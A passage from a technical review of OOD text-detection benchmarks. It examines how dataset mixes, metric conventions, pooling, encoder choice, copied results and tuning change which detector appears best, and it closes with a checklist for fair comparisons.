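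Holding out classes can remove most of those clues. On unseen News Category classes, the word-count classifier reached only 72.0%, below the 78.9% of a RoBERTa classifier trained without OOD texts. But on unseen DBPedia classes, the word-count classifier reached 99.6%, so holding out classes doesn't guarantee a hard test. Yang, Yu and Desell's "adjacent" benchmark holds out classes in the same way for images.

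Purpose-built OOD queries usually resemble ID texts in style because people write them for the same assistant. Chen and colleagues report that ID requests in CLINC150 average 8 tokens and out-of-scope requests 9, while both kinds average 7 in ROSTD. A detector therefore can't rely much on length and needs to distinguish intents.

The fourth protocol leaves a label-aware detector no classes to use. With a single class, the softmax probability is

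p_1 = exp(f_1) / exp(f_1) = 1

for every text. The cross-entropy loss is −log 1 = 0, so training on the label doesn't change the encoder, and the maximum softmax probability is the same for ID and OOD texts. The class-conditional Mahalanobis distance also reduces to the marginal one.

A label-blind detector that scores best under this protocol has only beaten other label-blind detectors. A fairer comparison is possible if the ID class has subclasses. For example, the computing subject in 20 Newsgroups combines five discussion groups, so researchers could train a label-aware detector to tell those groups apart and compare it with a label-blind detector trained on the same posts.

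### How averages decide the winner

Many papers rank detectors by their average over all pairs of datasets, so the mix of pairs can decide the winner. The FPR95 averages that Chen and colleagues report for each kind of shift with Mahalanobis distance show how. If b is the share of background-shift pairs in a benchmark, and new pairs resemble the existing ones, the overall averages in percent are:

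- pre-trained: 29.9b + 70.7(1 − b)
- fine-tuned: 81.0b + 33.9(1 − b)

The two are equal when 87.9b = 36.8, or b ≈ 0.42, so the pre-trained encoder does better when background-shift pairs make up more than about 42% of the benchmark. Chen and colleagues used four pairs of each kind, which gives the pre-trained encoder 50.3% against 57.4% (lower is better). With three background-shift pairs and five semantic-shift pairs, it would do worse, at 55.4% against 51.6%.

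Including or excluding a single dataset pair can change which encoder does better on average. Removing only the pair with SST-2 as ID and IMDB as OOD raises the pre-trained encoder's average to 57.4% and lowers the fine-tuned encoder's to 52.6%. The two datasets differ greatly in text length, which makes this pair unusually easy for pre-trained encoders.

The nine pairs used by Uppaal and colleagues are even less balanced, since only one tests new classes from the same source. With Mahalanobis distance, their pre-trained encoder averages an FPR95 of 10.6% over all nine, but on that one pair it accepts 93.9% of the articles from unseen classes.

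Adding more datasets doesn't necessarily make an average more reliable, because datasets whose results follow similar patterns provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tests. *Text-ADBench* reports that its tables of results have low rank, meaning a few underlying patterns account for most of the numbers, so researchers can predict many results from a small subset.

An average is useful to a developer only if its weights match the mix of inputs the developer expects. Suppose the bank expects nine questions about new intents for every OOD message from an unfamiliar source. If its results match those above, the pre-trained encoder would accept about 67% of these OOD messages and the fine-tuned encoder about 39%. With the opposite mix, the pre-trained encoder would accept about 34% and the fine-tuned encoder about 76%.

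### What the metrics hide

With IMDB as ID and SST-2 as OOD, one fine-tuned detector of Uppaal and colleagues had an AUPR of 99.4% or 14.7%, depending on the positive class. The main reason for the gap is the class proportions. Uppaal and colleagues list 50,000 IMDB test reviews and 1,821 SST-2 reviews, so only 3.5% of the test texts are OOD. Random guessing would give an AUPR of about 96.5% with ID as positive and 3.5% with OOD as positive. (Chen and colleagues list 25,000 IMDB test reviews, which would raise the second figure to 6.8%.)

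The same detector has an FPR95 of 74.1%. At that threshold, it catches about 472 of the 1,821 OOD reviews and wrongly flags 2,500 ID reviews, so only 16% of its flags are correct. With the same error rates on a test of 1,821 reviews of each kind, it would catch the same 472 but wrongly flag only 91, and 84% of its flags would be correct.

A poor detector can also have a high AUPR. When Wu and colleagues used the "miscellaneous" newsgroup as ID and posts on all other subjects as OOD, Xu and colleagues' method had an AUPR of 96.8% with OOD as the positive class. But 94.8% of the test posts were OOD, so random guessing would have done almost as well. The method's AUROC was only 62.3%, and at a threshold that caught 95% of the OOD posts, it wrongly flagged 92.8% of the ID posts.

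FPR95 doesn't depend on class proportions, but its meaning depends on which class is treated as positive. It is the share of OOD texts accepted when ID is the positive class, and the share of ID texts flagged when OOD is.

The false-positive rate at 95% recall can differ greatly depending on whether ID or OOD texts are treated as the positive class. Suppose ID distances follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and OOD distances follow one with a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 2. AUROC is 91% whichever class is positive. A threshold of 11.64 accepts 95% of ID texts and 25% of OOD texts. To catch 95% of OOD texts, the threshold has to drop to 9.71, which flags 61% of ID texts. The second rate is higher because OOD distances vary more, and some are as low as those of typical ID texts.

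Chen et al. and Uppaal et al. treat ID as the positive class, while Wu et al. and Arora et al. treat OOD as positive. For the maximum softmax probability with SST-2 as ID and IMDB as OOD, Chen et al. report an AUROC of 67.9% and an FPR95 of 90.5%, while Arora et al. report 66.2% and 76.5%. Chen et al.'s detector looks slightly better by AUROC but much worse by FPR95, probably in large part because the two FPR95 figures measure different errors.

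AUROC and FPR95 can rank methods differently, even within one study. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adding the supervised contrastive loss improved average AUROC from 80.4% to 82.2% but worsened average FPR95 from 57.4% to 60.4%. On unseen DBPedia classes, Arora and colleagues found that the classifier had the better AUROC but perplexity had the better FPR95.

### Two results for the same detector

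The largest conflict between these studies concerns perplexity on CLINC150. Chen and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2 on the ID requests and used perplexity as the score, but Chen and colleagues report an FPR95 of 97.4% and Wu and colleagues report 33.8%.

Different splits don't seem to be the cause of the conflict, because both papers list 15,000 training requests, 4,500 ID test requests and 1,000 OOD requests. The papers do use different positive classes, but that can't be the only cause, because the AUROC figures also conflict and don't depend on which class is positive.

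Training is a more likely explanation. Wu and colleagues trained for five passes. Chen and colleagues don't give the number of passes for GPT-2, but they followed the implementation of Arora and colleagues, who trained for one pass with the same learning rate and batch size (8) as Wu and colleagues. At that batch size, one pass through CLINC150 updates the model 1,875 times, and five passes update it 9,375 times.

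If too little training is the problem, it should matter most when the ID dataset is small. The table compares Chen and colleagues' perplexity results with those of the other two studies. The amount of training text is the number of training texts times their average length, using Chen and colleagues' figures.

| ID and OOD texts | Training text, tokens | AUROC, Chen and colleagues | AUROC, other study |
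|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, out-of-scope requests | 0.12 million | 50.5 | 89.8 (Wu and colleagues) |
| SST-2, IMDB | 0.13 million | 79.7 | 97.9 (Arora and colleagues) |
| ROSTD, out-of-scope requests | 0.21 million | 85.1 | 98.7 (Wu and colleagues) |
| News Category, other classes | 2.1 million | 57.9 | 60.2 (Arora and colleagues) |
| IMDB, SST-2 | 5.3 million | 98.5 | 96.9 (Arora and colleagues) |

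The studies differ by 14 to 39 points on the three small datasets but by less than 3 points on the two large ones. This fits the explanation, although Arora and colleagues also trained for only one pass on SST-2. They may have used a larger version of SST-2. Uppaal and colleagues list a version with 67,349 training texts, almost ten times as many as the 6,920 that Chen and colleagues used.

The three small datasets also have the shortest ID texts, so text length is another possible explanation. In an eight-token request, it matters considerably whether the program scores the first token or an end marker. Running Chen and colleagues' code for one pass and then for five would help separate the two explanations.

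Chen and colleagues' figures for the small datasets are probably too low. On ROSTD, Gangal and colleagues reached 95.4% with a plain likelihood score, much closer to Wu and colleagues' result. The error would also make perplexity look worse overall. Chen and colleagues report an average AUROC of 61.0% for perplexity under semantic shift. Substituting Wu and colleagues' results for CLINC150 and ROSTD raises this to 74.3%, about the same as the pre-trained encoder with Mahalanobis distance but still well below the encoder fine-tuned with labels, at 88.5%. This correction is rough because the two studies used different numbers of OOD texts from ROSTD.

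### Pooling, layers and encoders

Some choices unrelated to labels change the results as much as labels do. One is pooling, the method of combining token vectors into one vector for the text. Chen and colleagues compared three pooling methods on the same pre-trained RoBERTa, without retraining it. The table gives each method's average FPR95, in percent, with Mahalanobis distance.

| Vector used for the text | Background shift | Semantic shift |
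|---|---|---|
| Start marker, last layer | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| Mean of token vectors, last layer | 36.1 | 56.4 |
| Mean of token vectors, first and last layers | 36.0 | 47.5 |

Averaging token vectors, as in the last row, greatly reduces the apparent benefit of labels on new classes, but it also raises FPR95 by about 6 points under background shift.

Uppaal and colleagues found almost no difference between pooling with the start marker and pooling with the mean, but they tested this only on pairs with 20 Newsgroups as ID. Detection on those pairs is nearly perfect either way, so we can't tell from them whether pooling matters on harder pairs.

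Results also depend on which layer the vectors come from. Uppaal and colleagues took theirs from just before an extra layer in RoBERTa's classification head. Taking them from just after that layer raised average FPR95 on the seven cross-task pairs from 19.2% to 27.0% for the encoder fine-tuned with cross-entropy. Zhou, Liu and Chen had taken theirs from after it, so this choice may explain part of any difference between the two papers' results.

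Changing the encoder can reverse the overall ranking. The next table gives the break-even share for other encoders and pooling methods. Above this share of background-shift pairs, the pre-trained encoder has a lower average FPR95 than the fine-tuned one, which uses the start marker in every row.

| Pre-trained encoder and vector | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, mean of first and last layers | 23% |
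| RoBERTa-base, mean of last layer | 33% |
| RoBERTa-base, start marker | 42% |
| BERT-base, start marker | 63% |
| RoBERTa-large, start marker | 67% |

Half of the pairs in Chen and colleagues' benchmark are background shifts, so the pre-trained encoder wins with RoBERTa-base but loses with BERT and RoBERTa-large.

The choice of encoder also affects label-blind detectors. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of three encoders for Xu and colleagues' method on CLINC150, AUROC was 72.0% with GPT-2, 77.5% with BERT and 80.1% with RoBERTa. This 8-point range is ten times the gain that Wu and colleagues got from distillation on the same dataset.

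### Copied results and misprints

Researchers often copy a competing method's published results instead of rerunning the method. Wu and colleagues did both for some methods and marked the copied figures, so readers can compare the two. On the science newsgroups, their own method had an AUROC of 69.8%. The published figure for DATE was 69.7%, but their rerun gave 66.3%, so the new method's advantage is either 0.1 or 3.5 points.

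For Xu and colleagues' method on SST, the rerun instead scored higher than the published result, with an AUROC of 96.8% compared with 93.6%. The reruns varied by only about 0.1 to 0.2 points between repetitions, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap, but small differences in code, data preparation or settings could.

Copying results from earlier papers also spreads misprints. Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 3.41% for the fine-tuned encoder on News Category, but their average for semantic shift implies about 83.4%, so the first digit is probably missing. In their pooling comparison, Uppaal and colleagues label a column of near-perfect scores as a false-positive rate, which would mean that their detectors accepted every OOD text. Both errors are easy to spot, but researchers could unknowingly copy plausible wrong numbers, such as those in the repeated News Category row of Uppaal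 and colleagues' main results.

### Tuning and exposure to OOD texts

A detector looks better than it is if researchers choose its settings using the same OOD texts they test it on. Suppose the bank tries ten equally good settings, and chance shifts each measured AUROC by about 2 points. The highest-scoring one will look about 3 points better on the test than it will be on new messages.

Tuning of this kind can favour detectors that use labels or detectors that don't. Jin and colleagues used OOD texts to choose the number of clusters for a label-blind detector. Uppaal and colleagues report that, with the supervised contrastive loss, OOD detection was best at a temperature of 0.7 on IMDB and 0.1 on 20 Newsgroups. They also find k = 1 best for the kNN score. They don't report using a separate set of OOD texts to choose these values, so it is hard to tell how much the tuning improved their results.

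Wu and colleagues suspect that GPT-2's pre-training data included some of the OOD test texts, and publication dates allow a partial check. OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019, before CLINC150 and ROSTD were published later that year. On those datasets, a GPT-2 trained from scratch beat the fine-tuned one by only 2.0 and 0.4 points of AUROC. The advantage was often larger on older datasets. It was 3.9 points on SST and 11.0 on the recreation newsgroups, though only 2.3 on business articles from AG News.

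This pattern fits the suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because the datasets also differ in length and subject, and the fine-tuned model's AUROC of 98.7% on ROSTD left little room for improvement. The advantage on CLINC150 must have another cause, since GPT-2 could not have trained on requests that had not yet been published.

### What a fair comparison needs

The most reliable comparisons are made within one study and change one thing at a time. Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off between background and semantic shift with three encoders, three pooling methods and two distance scores, and averaged their main results over five runs. The trade-off's direction is much better supported than its size or which method is best overall, both of which depend on the encoder and the mix of datasets. Their results don't separate the effect of labels from that of additional training on the ID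 texts.

Small differences between results from different papers are the least reliable. A gap of two or three AUROC points is no larger than the differences between published and repeated results for the same method.

*Text-ADBench* makes fairer comparisons easier by releasing its embeddings and code, so that other researchers can test new scores on exactly the same vectors. A comparison designed to measure the effect of class labels would also need the following controls:

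| Part of the comparison | What to hold fixed | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | model, layer and pooling | results for at least two encoders |
| Training on ID texts | texts, number of passes and stopping rule, with and without labels | the encoder with no further training as well |
| Score | one label-free score for every encoder | the effect of adding class means, separately |
| Test texts | the same ID and OOD texts, with similar lengths where possible | each pair and each kind of shift separately |
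| Metrics | the positive class and the definition of FPR95 | AUROC, FPR95, and both versions of AUPR with their chance levels |
| Tuning | the number of settings tried, using ID validation texts only | every setting tried and how the researchers chose one |
| Competing methods | code and data preparation | published results beside repeated ones |
| Chance | the number of runs | the mean and spread over those runs |
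| Pre-training | OOD texts written after the encoder's training data | the dates of both |
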